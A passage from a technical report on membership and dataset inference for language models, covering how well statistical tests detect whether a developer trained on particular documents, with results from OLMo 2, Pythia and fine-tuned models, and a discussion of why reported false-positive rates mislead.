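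The verifier should also test the text in the form that the developer trained on. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as text derived from LaTeX, the format authors write them in. When they scored the same papers using text extracted from PDFs, the effect was about 35% as large, with a 95% interval from 10% to 53%. A publisher may hold clean files while the developer trained on a badly converted copy, and that mismatch could hide most of the evidence.

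### How close the reference model has to be

The experiment compared the exact counterfactual with two references that a verifier might actually obtain. One was another official run of the final stage, with the same data in a different random order, and the other was the checkpoint from before that stage. The last two columns use the standardized ratio.

| Reference | AUC of the plain ratio | TPR at 1% FPR, one threshold | TPR at 1% FPR, threshold per kind of document |
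|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 8.8% | 31.4% |
| Final stage re-run in another order | 0.745 | 8.1% | 20.2% |
| Checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Changing the order of the data has little effect on scores. On text that neither run had seen, the scores of two official runs with different seeds differed by almost nothing on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats per token. The checkpoint is a poor reference because it missed the whole final stage. After its score is subtracted, the difference still reflects everything the model learned from that stage's 50 billion tokens, including general improvements that raise some documents' probabilities more than others.

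The test would therefore catch almost no single documents if the developer loaded an old checkpoint into the enclave as the reference, which is the arrangement that takes the least compute. The developer would instead have to repeat the training stage in which the disputed document supposedly entered, leaving that document out. Even the re-run in the table may overstate how well the method works, because it used the exact official data mixture. An outsider working from a published description would do worse, and a developer that had lost track of its data might too.

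### Repetition, forgetting and later training

Repeated exposure makes a document much easier to detect. The same experiment inserted some arXiv papers between 2 and 32 times, spread through the stage:

| Copies | Average effect, nats per token | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | not given |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 100% |

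The effect is almost proportional to the number of copies. These figures use the plain ratio, the exact counterfactual and a threshold for arXiv papers alone. They support the trend convincingly but not the exact rates, because each row above one copy uses about 100 pairs, or 40 in the last row, so one or two non-members determine the threshold.

Tests on the final model alone don't show how much of this evidence training erases. In that model, a document inserted near the start of the stage was about as detectable as one inserted near the end. Banaei and colleagues also scored every document on checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates. For documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates, the effect peaked at 0.0843 nats per token and then fell by about four-fifths. For documents inserted after update 20,000, it peaked at 0.0217 and fell by 18%. Early documents had a larger initial effect because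 the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, declined steadily to zero. Their effect also had longer to fade, and the two differences nearly cancelled. A different learning-rate schedule could give a different result.

Checkpoints could therefore be worth testing as well as using as references. A checkpoint saved soon after the model trained on an early document would show an effect several times larger than the final model does. But the parties would need to know roughly when that training happened, and a developer that truthfully denies using the document has no date to give.

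Further training to turn the model into an assistant preserves 89% of the average effect, but it weakens the test for single documents more than that figure suggests. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and from 0.962 to 0.745 for Stack Exchange posts. The correlation between each pair's effect before and after this training was only 0.32, so different documents often stood out afterward. The comparison also relied on giving the reference model identical assistant training, which a verifier testing a deployed assistant would need the developer to do.

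### Other tests of pretrained models

The OLMo experiment used one reference model at a time. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tested whether using many would work better. They trained over 4,000 models on samples of C4, a large collection of web text, and ran LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each document was in the training data of about half the reference models. Most experiments used 128 reference models, because adding more barely helped.

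For models trained once on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard recipe for getting the most from a fixed amount of compute, the results were:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The AUC never reached 0.7 and did not rise or fall steadily with size. LiRA was also unreliable on particular documents. Many of its decisions changed so much with the random seed used for training that Hayes and colleagues could not distinguish them statistically from coin flips. The AUC can still be above chance because it averages over many documents. The instability would matter to a court or regulator deciding about one document.

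Detection improved with extra passes over the data. The AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. When a 44-million-parameter model trained twice on half the data, keeping the total number of tokens the same, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. However, the second pass produced no significant gain at the low false-positive rates an accuser would need.

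LiRA takes too much compute to use on a frontier model. If one training run takes 10²⁶ operations, training 128 reference models takes more than 10²⁸. With only one reference model and no estimate of how much each document's score varies, LiRA ranks documents in the same order as the reference ratio.

Larger models have had less rigorous tests. In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) applied 18 methods to OLMo 2 assistants with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The models already existed, so they could not assign documents at random and instead chose members and non-members with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. They then tried to tell the groups apart without the model, using only word counts, and did no better than chance.

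The best methods reached an average AUC of 0.68. They included the zlib score, one of the oldest and simplest on the list. Its average rose from 0.63 at 1 billion parameters to 0.70 at 13 billion and 0.72 at 32 billion, while the average for all methods that need no labelled examples levelled off after 13 billion. The methods succeeded mostly on collections of mathematics problems. The more effective methods averaged 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, but 0.62 on web pages and 0.50 on scientific papers.

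These figures are higher than the 0.52 to 0.57 that the same kinds of score achieved in the coin-flip experiment. Some of the gap probably reflects memorization, since the GSM8K questions appeared six times in the training data on average. But Shi and colleagues did not match documents by their difficulty for the model, which is what these scores measure. Their member and non-member questions could differ in ways that word counts don't detect.

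Access to the weights also allows other tests. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* reports very strong results from gradients, which show how training on a document would change each weight. The method learns to recognize training data from a random sample of under 0.001% of it, which the developer could supply. An enclave could compute the gradients without revealing them. Gradients may be the best argument for giving a test more than token probabilities. But the OLMo experiment did not include them, so there is no comparable figure for documents included or excluded by coin flip.

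### Fine-tuned models

Detection is far easier when a developer has fine-tuned a finished model on a small dataset, because the dataset is tiny relative to the model, training usually passes over it several times, and the original model is an almost ideal reference.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. Both models usually find the correctly predicted tokens easy, so those tokens reveal little. At the wrong positions, the method adds up all the increases in log-probability since before fine-tuning, adds up all the decreases, and divides:

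EZ score = P / N

P is the total increase and N is the total decrease. If the actual tokens at these positions gained a total of 6 nats in some places and lost a total of 2 in others, the score is 3. The test runs each model only once on each text.

They fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for three passes on 10,000 texts of 128 tokens each. That is about 0.01 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the main experiments of Hayes and colleagues. At a 1% FPR, the test identified 66.3% of members from a Wikipedia dataset and 82.6% from XSum, a set of BBC news articles. At a 0.1% FPR, it identified 14.0% and 33.1%.

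The method of fine-tuning matters enormously. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, whereas LoRA, a cheaper technique, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. On the same news articles, the TPR at a 1% FPR was:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

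So a verifier has a reasonable chance of checking whether a developer fully fine-tuned a model on a particular small set of documents, such as safety examples. If the model was trained with LoRA, a negative result would be very weak evidence that the documents were not used. The high figures also may not apply to the instruction data of a large commercial assistant. In *OLMO-DETECT*, the effective methods averaged only about 0.6 AUC on documents from the first stage of assistant training, which used over 860,000 examples for OLMo 2 1B. But those methods did not compare the assistant with the model it started from, and that comparison might have detected more.

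### What carries over to frontier models

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured models' capacity to memorize by training small ones on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. GPT-style models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, models memorized individual examples until they reached their capacity, then relied more on general patterns. The researchers used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to derive a scaling law in which membership inference gets easier as a model grows and harder as its dataset grows. They predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for membership inference to work reliably on the average document.

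One of their examples is a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. If it spread this capacity evenly across the tokens, a 1,000-token document would get about 2 bits.

The same arithmetic suggests that the OLMo experiment overstates how detectable an average pretraining document is. Its effect of 0.0221 nats per token equals about 0.032 bits. A trace of that size from every token in the 50-billion-token final stage would total 1.6 billion bits, which is within the roughly 3.6 billion bits that a model with 1 billion parameters can store. The same trace from each of the 4 trillion earlier tokens would add up to about 130 billion bits, or 35 times the capacity. This implies that most documents from the long first stage leave a much fainter trace than those the experiment inserted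 near the end, although the check is rough because it applies a limit measured on random strings to ordinary text. The experiment also placed every document at the start of a training window, which may have made detection easier.

Adding parameters alone should make members easier to detect, since LiRA caught more of them when Hayes and colleagues enlarged the model but kept the dataset fixed. But developers usually increase the data too, so the number of tokens per parameter is more relevant. OLMo 2 1B trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter. Frontier developers rarely publish this ratio, but a model with 1 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens would have only 50 tokens per parameter. Its capacity would be about 0.07 bits per token, far more than the 8-billion-parameter model has, if the capacity estimate holds for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

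A low ratio would probably not be enough by itself. The models that Hayes and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter had a capacity of 0.18 bits per token, and the AUC was still below 0.7 after a single pass, even with 128 reference models.

The number of times a document appears in the data may matter more. Large training runs often use most of their data only once, and developers remove many duplicates beforehand. A paywalled report that appeared once is therefore close to the worst case for a verifier. Many copies of a famous novel or a popular benchmark question may remain, and developers sometimes repeat data that they consider high quality. But repetition doesn't guarantee detection. The web pages in *OLMO-DETECT* appeared nine times on average, and the more effective methods reached an AUC of only 0.62. Those methods lacked a close reference model, and many of the copies may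 have come early in a very long training run.

There appears to be no published experiment above 10 billion parameters that randomly assigned documents to pretraining and then tested for them with a close reference model. Until someone runs one, a verifier who reports a false-positive rate for a single document in a frontier model's pretraining data is extrapolating from much smaller models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested models with up to 12 billion parameters on training and held-out documents from the same collection, and the methods it tried mostly performed close to chance. *OLMO-DETECT* reaches 32 billion parameters, but it matched documents after the fact.

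## Testing whether a whole dataset was used

A test that detects only a few per cent of documents individually can still show clearly whether a set of a thousand was used. The random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, while a shift that training causes in all of them stays the same size. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average effect within a pair was 0.0221 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. Averaging over 100 pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.0031, about a seventh of the effect.

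Banaei and colleagues drew random groups of members and non-members and compared the groups' mean scores. With the exact counterfactual as the reference, the AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 for groups of 10 and 0.990 for groups of 20. With the checkpoint from before the final stage as the reference, the AUC for groups of 10 was only 0.771.

Researchers call this kind of test dataset inference. *Dataset Inference* (2021) introduced it for image classifiers, as a way to show that someone had stolen a model or its training data. The paper proves that, for a simple linear model, tests of single records get weaker as the training set grows, but a test that pools many records does not. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds, in experiments on language models, that membership inference works only when the test pools many documents.

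### LLM Dataset Inference

In 2024 Maini, Jia and colleagues, in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted the method to language models. They imagine a trusted arbiter who can read the model's loss on any text, a role that an enclave could fill. In the market research firm's dispute, the test would go as follows:

1. The firm supplies a suspect set (its published reports) and a held-out set (similar reports that it never released). The two sets must come from the same distribution, meaning that they differ only by chance, and the developer must never have had the held-out set.
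2. The arbiter splits each set into two parts, A and B.
3. For every document in part A, the arbiter computes 52 membership scores. They include the loss, zlib and Min-K% scores, comparisons with reference models, and comparisons with altered copies of the text that contain typos or synonyms.
4. A linear regression learns how to weight the scores so that they best separate the suspect documents, labelled 0, from the held-out ones, labelled 1.
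5. The arbiter applies these weights to part B and runs a one-sided t-test, which asks whether the suspect documents average closer to 0 than the held-out ones by more than chance would explain.

The method learns how to weight the scores because no single score worked on every kind of text. One group of scores, based on altered copies, had an AUC of 0.70 on philosophy papers and 0.32 on medical abstracts. The t-test is run on fresh documents, in part B, because a regression with 52 scores will always find something that separates the two sets in part A. A chance pattern will not reappear in part B, but a real difference will, even one in topic or style that has nothing to do with training. The t-test cannot distinguish that kind of difference from an effect of training, so the method depends on the two sets having the same distribution.

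Maini and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, which were trained on the Pile, a public text collection with official held-out portions. With 1,000 texts, the p-value for the largest model was below 0.001 on 19 of the Pile's subsets and 0.01 on the twentieth. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. To check for false positives, the researchers compared two groups of 500 held-out texts from each subset, and the p-values ranged from 0.58 to 1.00.

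That check is encouraging but small. A test with a true false-positive rate of 10% would get through 20 subsets without an error about 12% of the time. Many of the p-values are also close to 1 because of how the method combines results from ten random splits:

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

Ten unremarkable p-values of 0.5 combine to 0.999. This makes the test cautious, which suits an accuser who wants to avoid false positives. But the result also depended on how the researchers handled outliers. They tried six methods, and three produced at least one false positive at their threshold of 0.1. They recommend one of the three that produced none. The signed plan would have to specify which method to use.

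In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran the method again on four Pythia models and four Pile subsets, with 2,000 texts from each subset. It gave the right answer in 28 of 32 cases. In the other four, it failed to detect training on web pages from Common Crawl. The method did worse on medical models that developers had fine-tuned on exam questions. It missed the training questions from one exam dataset in all seven models, and those from another in three. It also gave false positives in cases where the held-out questions probably differed from the suspect ones.

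### How many documents a test needs

Suppose that a verifier has n matched pairs, each made up of a suspected member and a known non-member, and subtracts the non-member's score from the other. Let δ be the average difference that training causes and σ the standard deviation of the differences. The effect size is d = δ / σ. The test divides the observed average by its standard error:

z = average difference / (σ / √n)

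If the developer did not train on the suspect documents, z follows roughly a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time, so the verifier sets the threshold there. If the developer did train on them, the mean of z is d√n. A normal variable has an 80% chance of exceeding a value 0.842 standard deviations below its mean, so 80% power requires:

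d√n = 1.645 + 0.842

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / d² ≈ 6.19 / d²

The OLMo 2 effect size of 0.71 gives 12.3, which rounds up to 13 pairs. As a check, Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their results, and the test detected training in 81% of the draws. Other conditions need more pairs or fewer:

| Reference and score | d | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counterfactual, standardized ratio | 1.04 | 7 |
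| Exact counterfactual, plain ratio | 0.71 | 13 |
| Final stage re-run in another order, plain ratio | 0.68 | 14 |
| Exact counterfactual, plain ratio, both models after assistant training | 0.55 | 21 |
| Checkpoint from before the final stage, plain ratio | 0.27 | 87 |

The 7 comes from redrawing pairs, because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are very small. The formula gives 85 for the last row, and the published figure of 87 presumably uses an effect size with more decimal places. A weak reference is a much smaller problem when testing a whole dataset than a single document, since most publishers can assemble 87 pairs.

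A verifier making a serious accusation would probably want a false-positive rate below 5%. At 0.1%, the threshold rises from 1.645 to 3.09, and the verifier needs about two and a half times as many pairs, roughly 31 with the exact counterfactual and 220 with the old checkpoint.

These numbers assume that the pairs are matched by source, length and difficulty, and that the training document in each pair was chosen at random. They also assume that the developer trained on every suspect document during the final stage. Because the formula squares d, halving the average effect quadruples the number of pairs needed. If the developer used only one in ten of the documents, the test needs about a hundred times as many pairs, or more than 1,200 even with the best reference. The same increase applies to documents from early in a long training run if their trace is a tenth as strong.

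Without a reference model, the test needs far more text. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC can be converted into an effect size. On that assumption, the surprise score, with an AUC of 0.566, would need about 220 documents on each side, and the plain loss score, with an AUC of 0.519, would need about 2,700. This is broadly consistent with the 100 to 1,000 texts that Maini and colleagues needed, since their method combines many scores but mostly lacks a close reference model.

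Adding documents does not help if the two sets are mismatched. Suppose the firm's published reports score 0.005 nats per token higher than its unreleased ones only because an editor polished them. Across 1,000 pairs with the OLMo 2 spread, that gap is about five standard errors, so the test would give strong but false evidence that the developer trained on the published reports.

### Making held-out documents

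Few data owners keep a private set of documents that matches what they published. Maini and colleagues suggest using rejected drafts of a book chapter, but these may differ from the final version in ways that affect their scores. Even a random split may not be enough. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, randomly divided one blogger's posts, fine-tuned a model on some of them, and found that the standard test wrongly indicated that the model had also been trained on others.

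They propose generating the held-out set instead. Their method cuts the suspect documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them and divides them into two groups. It fine-tunes Llama 3 8B on one group to learn the author's style. It then splits each snippet in the other group in two and has the fine-tuned model write a new ending. The real endings form the suspect set and the generated endings form the held-out set, so each real ending is paired with a generated one that follows the same opening words.

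To measure how realistic the endings were, Zhao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell real text from generated text. Its AUC was 0.522, close to chance. When they asked GPT-4 to paraphrase the documents instead, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.990, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

Even a small remaining difference between the real and generated endings could cause a false positive, so the method adds a calibration step. One classifier tries to tell the endings apart using the text alone, and a second also uses the tested model's membership scores. The scores should add little to what the text provides unless the model trained on the documents. A final t-test checks whether the second classifier separates the pairs better than the first. When Zhao and colleagues removed the calibration step, the test gave a positive result whether or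 not the model had trained on the documents.

On the blog posts, the full method gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts that the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts that it had not. A second experiment tested Pythia 1B on 16 subsets of the Pile, using 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic endings to train the classifiers and another 1,000 of each for the t-test. The p-values were 0.04 or less for all 16 training sets and above 0.05 for all 16 sets that the model had not seen. But four of the unseen sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used for the original method, the test would have wrongly identified those four sets as training data.

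The approach also needs a lot of text. Zarzecki and colleagues gave the generator only 2,000 texts from each of four Pile subsets, about the size of a typical benchmark. A classifier could easily tell real endings from generated ones, with AUCs from 0.79 to 0.90. The test was right in 12 of 32 cases and never detected training. With synthetic sets released by Zhao and colleagues, whose generator was trained on nearly all of each subset, the test was right in 23 of 32 cases. It gave no false positives but still missed 9 of the 16 training sets.

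The market research firm may be in a better position than the owner of a benchmark, because a thousand reports of 4,096 tokens would yield 64,000 snippets. But its unreleased reports are probably still more useful to it than synthetic ones, if they resemble the published reports closely enough.

### From a collection to a list of documents

A test result for a whole collection doesn't show which documents the developer used. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) sets out a single procedure for testing individual documents, testing a whole collection and identifying the documents that were probably used.

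It starts by splitting each document into passages. A regression combines several membership scores for each passage, with weights learned from documents whose status the developer has confirmed. The method turns each passage's combined score into a p-value by comparing it with passages from known non-members. It then combines the J passages of a document as follows:

document score = (1/J) Σ cot(π pⱼ)

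The cotangent gives very small p-values a lot of weight. If one passage out of eight has a p-value of 0.01 and the rest have 0.5, the document scores about 4.0, compared with 0 if all eight have 0.5. The ordinary average of the p-values would barely differ between the two cases. This weighting is useful when the model has memorized only one paragraph of a long report. Comparing the document's score with those of a separate set of known non-member documents then gives the document its own p-value.

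A developer could lie about which documents in the regression were members. That would produce bad weights and make the test less likely to detect members, but it would not raise the false-positive rate, because the verifier can supply the non-members for the final comparison.

To test the whole collection, Niu and colleagues compare the full distribution of its document scores with that of the known non-members. They measure the gap between the distributions, then repeatedly shuffle the labels to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large. Unlike the one-sided t-test, this test responds to any difference, including a change in spread. It could catch a developer that had trained the model to assign the suspect documents unusually low probabilities, but it would also flag documents that weren't used in training and are merely harder to predict than the comparison set.

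To pick out individual documents, the framework uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of non-members among the documents that the test names. The verifier sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest rank r for which:

p-value at rank r ≤ (r / m) × q

The test ranks the documents from smallest p-value to largest. The limit for each document is its rank times q, divided by the number of documents, where q is the permitted false discovery rate. The test finds the last document whose p-value is at or below its limit, and selects every document up to that rank. With five documents and a q of 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60, the test selects the first three documents.

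An ordinary false-positive rate doesn't limit the share of errors among the named documents when members are rare. Benjamini–Hochberg requires stronger evidence when few documents stand out, so it then names almost none. Its limit holds on average over many audits, and any one list may contain a larger share of errors. The procedure also needs many known non-members. Naming just one document out of 100 at a q of 10% requires a p-value of 0.001 or less, which takes at least 999 known non-members.

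Niu and colleagues tested collections of 30, 50 and 100 documents, using a 5% level for the collection test and a q of 10% for the list. The last two columns are for collections in which half of the documents were members:

| Data and model | AUC, single documents | TPR at 1% FPR | Collections detected | Members named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers from pretraining, Pythia 6.9B | 0.755 | 15.6% | 75–100% | under 10% |
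| Synthetic articles, Pythia 2.8B fine-tuned for ten passes | 0.848 | 15.2% | 97–100% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned for two passes | 0.970 | 53.5% | 100% | about 75% |

The share of wrongly named documents stayed below 10% in all the main experiments. But even when every arXiv paper in a collection was a member, the procedure named only 11–13% of them. The collection test also weakened when members were rare, detecting 9–26% of the collections when only 10% of the synthetic articles were members.

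The arXiv result is surprisingly good, given that Niu and colleagues tested the model without a close reference. Min-K% alone had an AUC of only 0.544 on the same papers, so combining scores accounts for most of the gain. The regression learned from labelled papers, so it may have picked up small differences between the Pile's training and held-out portions as well as the effect of training. That would inflate the detection rate without producing false positives, because the papers used to check for false positives and the comparison papers both came from the held-out portions.

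Banaei and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a q of 5%, to documents they had assigned by coin flip. When half of the candidates were members, the procedure flagged none of the 4,832 members using the plain reference ratio and about 54 using the standardized ratio. Screening each kind of document separately raised this to 1,265, but also flagged 36 non-members. Separate screening flagged 170 documents when members made up 20% of the candidates, and only 5 when members made up 5%. All the results used the exact counterfactual as the reference.

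The error limits hold only if the non-members among the suspect documents are interchangeable with the comparison documents. Niu and colleagues prove that a departure from this adds at most δ to each error rate, where δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and ideal joint distributions of scores give to any event. If δ is 0.1, a 5% limit becomes 15%. The guarantee can be weak for a big collection, because δ covers all the scores together and a slight mismatch in each document can add up to a large δ.

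### How much of the dataset the developer used

A yes-or-no test can mislead when a developer used only part of a dataset. If a company claimed to have trained on a full set of safety examples but used only half of them, a powerful test would still find clear evidence of training. The share used can also matter in a copyright case, since American fair-use law considers how much of a work someone used.

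The simplest estimate compares averages. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) gives this formula for the share of the tested documents that the developer did not use:

unused share = (μ₁ − μ_test) / (μ₁ − μ₀)

The unused share of the dataset is (μ₁ − μ_test) / (μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ is the mean score of known members, μ₀ that of known non-members and μ_test that of the tested documents. If these means are 0.046, 0.024 and 0.030 respectively, the unused share is 0.016 / 0.022, or about 73%, so the developer used about 27%.

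The precision of such an estimate also depends on the effect size d. With n matched pairs and a known average effect of training, the standard error of the estimated share is roughly 1 / (d√n). For 1,000 pairs and the OLMo 2 effect size of 0.71, that is 4.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 9 points either way. With the old checkpoint as the reference, the interval extends about 23 points either way, so a verifier could distinguish full use from half use, but not 80% from 100%. A verifier needs some known members to estimate the average effect, and uncertainty in that estimate would widen both intervals.

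Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, estimate the fraction of a dataset used in training by guessing whether individual records were used, then correcting for the known error rates of those guesses. For example, if a test flags 16% of records used in training and 5% of records that weren't, and flags 8% of a collection, the developer used about (8 − 5) / (16 − 5), or 27%, of the collection. They report a maximum error below 10 percentage points, with about a three-hundredth of the computation required by the statistically optimal method.

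Their method still requires reference models. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training even one for an image generator with 1.5 billion parameters would take over 1,500 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. The paper's alternative takes 42.5 minutes for 1,000 images. It creates synthetic non-members by redrawing each suspect image with a different type of image generator. It also passes the original images through part of that generator, so both groups carry the same digital artefacts. A standard statistical method then estimates which mixture of members and non-members best explains the scores.

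With 1,000 images, the average error was 6 to 13 percentage points for four image generators that build a picture piece by piece, and 22 to 28 points for a diffusion model, which starts from noise and gradually removes it. Some individual estimates for the piece-by-piece generators were also off by more than 25 points. Łapacz and colleagues did not test language models. A version for text would need synthetic documents that are very hard to tell from real ones, and the method of Zhao and colleagues struggled to produce these when it had only 2,000 texts to learn from.

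## Why reported false-positive rates mislead

To measure a test's false-positive rate, researchers need documents they know the model did not train on. Most developers publish neither their training data nor a held-out set, so from 2023 many researchers relied on dates. They treated texts from before a model's training cutoff (the date of its newest training data) as members and later texts as non-members. But old and new texts differ in many ways unrelated to training. A test can score well by detecting those differences, and its reported false-positive rate then means little in a real dispute.

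### Benchmarks that separated old texts from new

WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark of this kind, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The best published method, Min-K%++, identified 43.2% of the members at a 5% FPR. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports two methods that did better at the same FPR without querying any language model. The first extracted the dates in each text and classified the text as a member if the latest date was before 2023, which caught 52.3% of members. The second, a classifier trained on word counts from 80% of the texts, caught 94.7% of the members in the remaining 20%.

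On each of seven more datasets, a classifier with no access to the model also beat the best published result. For one set of arXiv papers, the classifier guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This caught 10.6% of members with no false positives, while the best published attack caught 5.9% at a 1% FPR. Choosing members and non-members from adjacent months narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With members from February 2023 and non-members from March, a list of telltale words still caught 2.7% of members at a 1% FPR, compared with 2.5% for the best attack. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a formatting command for a conference with a March deadline.

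In the survey *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) counted at least ten new attacks that researchers had evaluated on data collected this way. The survey also shows how hard it is to repair such a dataset. Meeus and other researchers had earlier built a set of Project Gutenberg books in which members and non-members had similar original publication dates, between 1850 and 1910. A word-count classifier still separated them almost perfectly, because the website had changed the standard text at the start and end of its books. After the researchers cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89, partly because the books the site released later contained fewer racial slurs.

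Random splits remove the problem. On the official training and held-out portions of the Pile, the word-count classifier's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55, about what guessing would give. The published attacks also did little better than guessing on these portions.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* measures the effect on false positives by setting thresholds that give a 1% FPR on Wikipedia pages written after August 2023, then applying them to held-out pages from the same period as the training data. For four attacks on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the true FPR was between 7.5% and 10.3%. Even with thresholds set on arXiv papers from the month after the training cutoff, it was 3.2% to 4.5%. Newer text tends to be harder for the model to predict, so a threshold that newer pages rarely cross is too low for older ones. A verifier who set the threshold on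 newer pages would report a 1% risk of a false accusation when the real risk was up to ten times higher.

The same could happen in the market research firm's dispute. If the firm's unreleased reports are mostly recent and its published ones are older, the published reports may score higher whether or not the developer trained on them.

### The null-hypothesis argument

Zhang and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not fully solve the problem. They define the FPR as how often the test would flag a document across repeated trainings of the model without that document. The usual substitute is the share of other documents that the test flags on a single model, and nothing guarantees that the two rates are close.

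The "bad model" example shows how large the gap between measured and true FPR can be. Suppose that when the developer leaves out document x, the model's loss on x is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on chance events in training. The loss on every other unseen document is always 1. A test that flags any document with a loss below 0.5 never flags those other documents, so its measured FPR is zero, but its true FPR for x is 50%. Adding more comparison documents would never reveal this, because the variation is between training runs and the verifier has only one model.

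Real documents are not that extreme, but Hayes and colleagues found many whose verdicts changed with the random seed.

An outsider can't retrain a commercial model many times without x, because the training data and method are secret and each run costs too much. Zhang and colleagues examine three substitutes that researchers have used, and reject all of them as proof. The first compares x with texts from after the cutoff, which has the problem just described. The second compares texts from just before and just after the cutoff. This can only support claims about documents published shortly before the cutoff, and the developer may have collected that source a year before the cutoff. Some developers also train on material from after their official cutoff, so the supposed non-members may be members.

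The third substitute is held-out material such as unpublished drafts. Even a draft as polished as the published text isn't a fair comparison, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have published "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone". In their example, a developer removes every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model still learns about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites, so it gives the published text a higher probability than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it. A test that uses the unpublished version as its non-member would wrongly indicate that the developer trained on the book.

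A correct comparison would require replacing Harry Potter with Leo Osborne everywhere on the web and retraining the model. The same reasoning weakens part of the case some authors brought against OpenAI. They cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books, but a model could learn to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

The market research firm has this problem too. Journalists may have quoted figures from its published reports, but nobody outside the firm has quoted the unreleased ones, so a developer that trained only on the news coverage could fail the test.

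Zhang and colleagues accept some other kinds of evidence, such as random strings that the owner planted in the data, because their false-positive rate can be calculated without retraining a model.

### Which premises an enclave removes

The argument applies to outsiders, who can't train a reference model because the developer's data and training code are secret. If the developer loaded its declared data and code into an enclave, the enclave could train one, and secrecy would no longer prevent the verifier from sampling from the null hypothesis.

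The compute needed to repeat training is still an obstacle, although a smaller one if the disputed document entered training late and the enclave has to repeat only the final stage. Even then, a single re-run shows only one way the model might have turned out without the document. Without assumptions about the distribution of scores, a p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 re-runs, just as it requires at least 99 non-member documents when the verifier compares documents.

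The OLMo 2 results suggest an approach that needs less compute but makes the extra assumption that score differences between runs follow a bell curve. On unseen text, the differences between two official runs had a standard deviation of only 0.0075 nats per token, so a document would have to gain 2.33 × 0.0075, or about 0.0175, to be flagged at a 1% FPR. The average gain from a single exposure, 0.0221, exceeds this threshold, so the test might catch half of the members or more, compared with 3.8% in the experiment. This estimate is optimistic because some documents vary more between runs than others, and extreme differences may be more common than a bell curve predicts. A few extra re-runs would help identify documents like the one in the "bad model" example.

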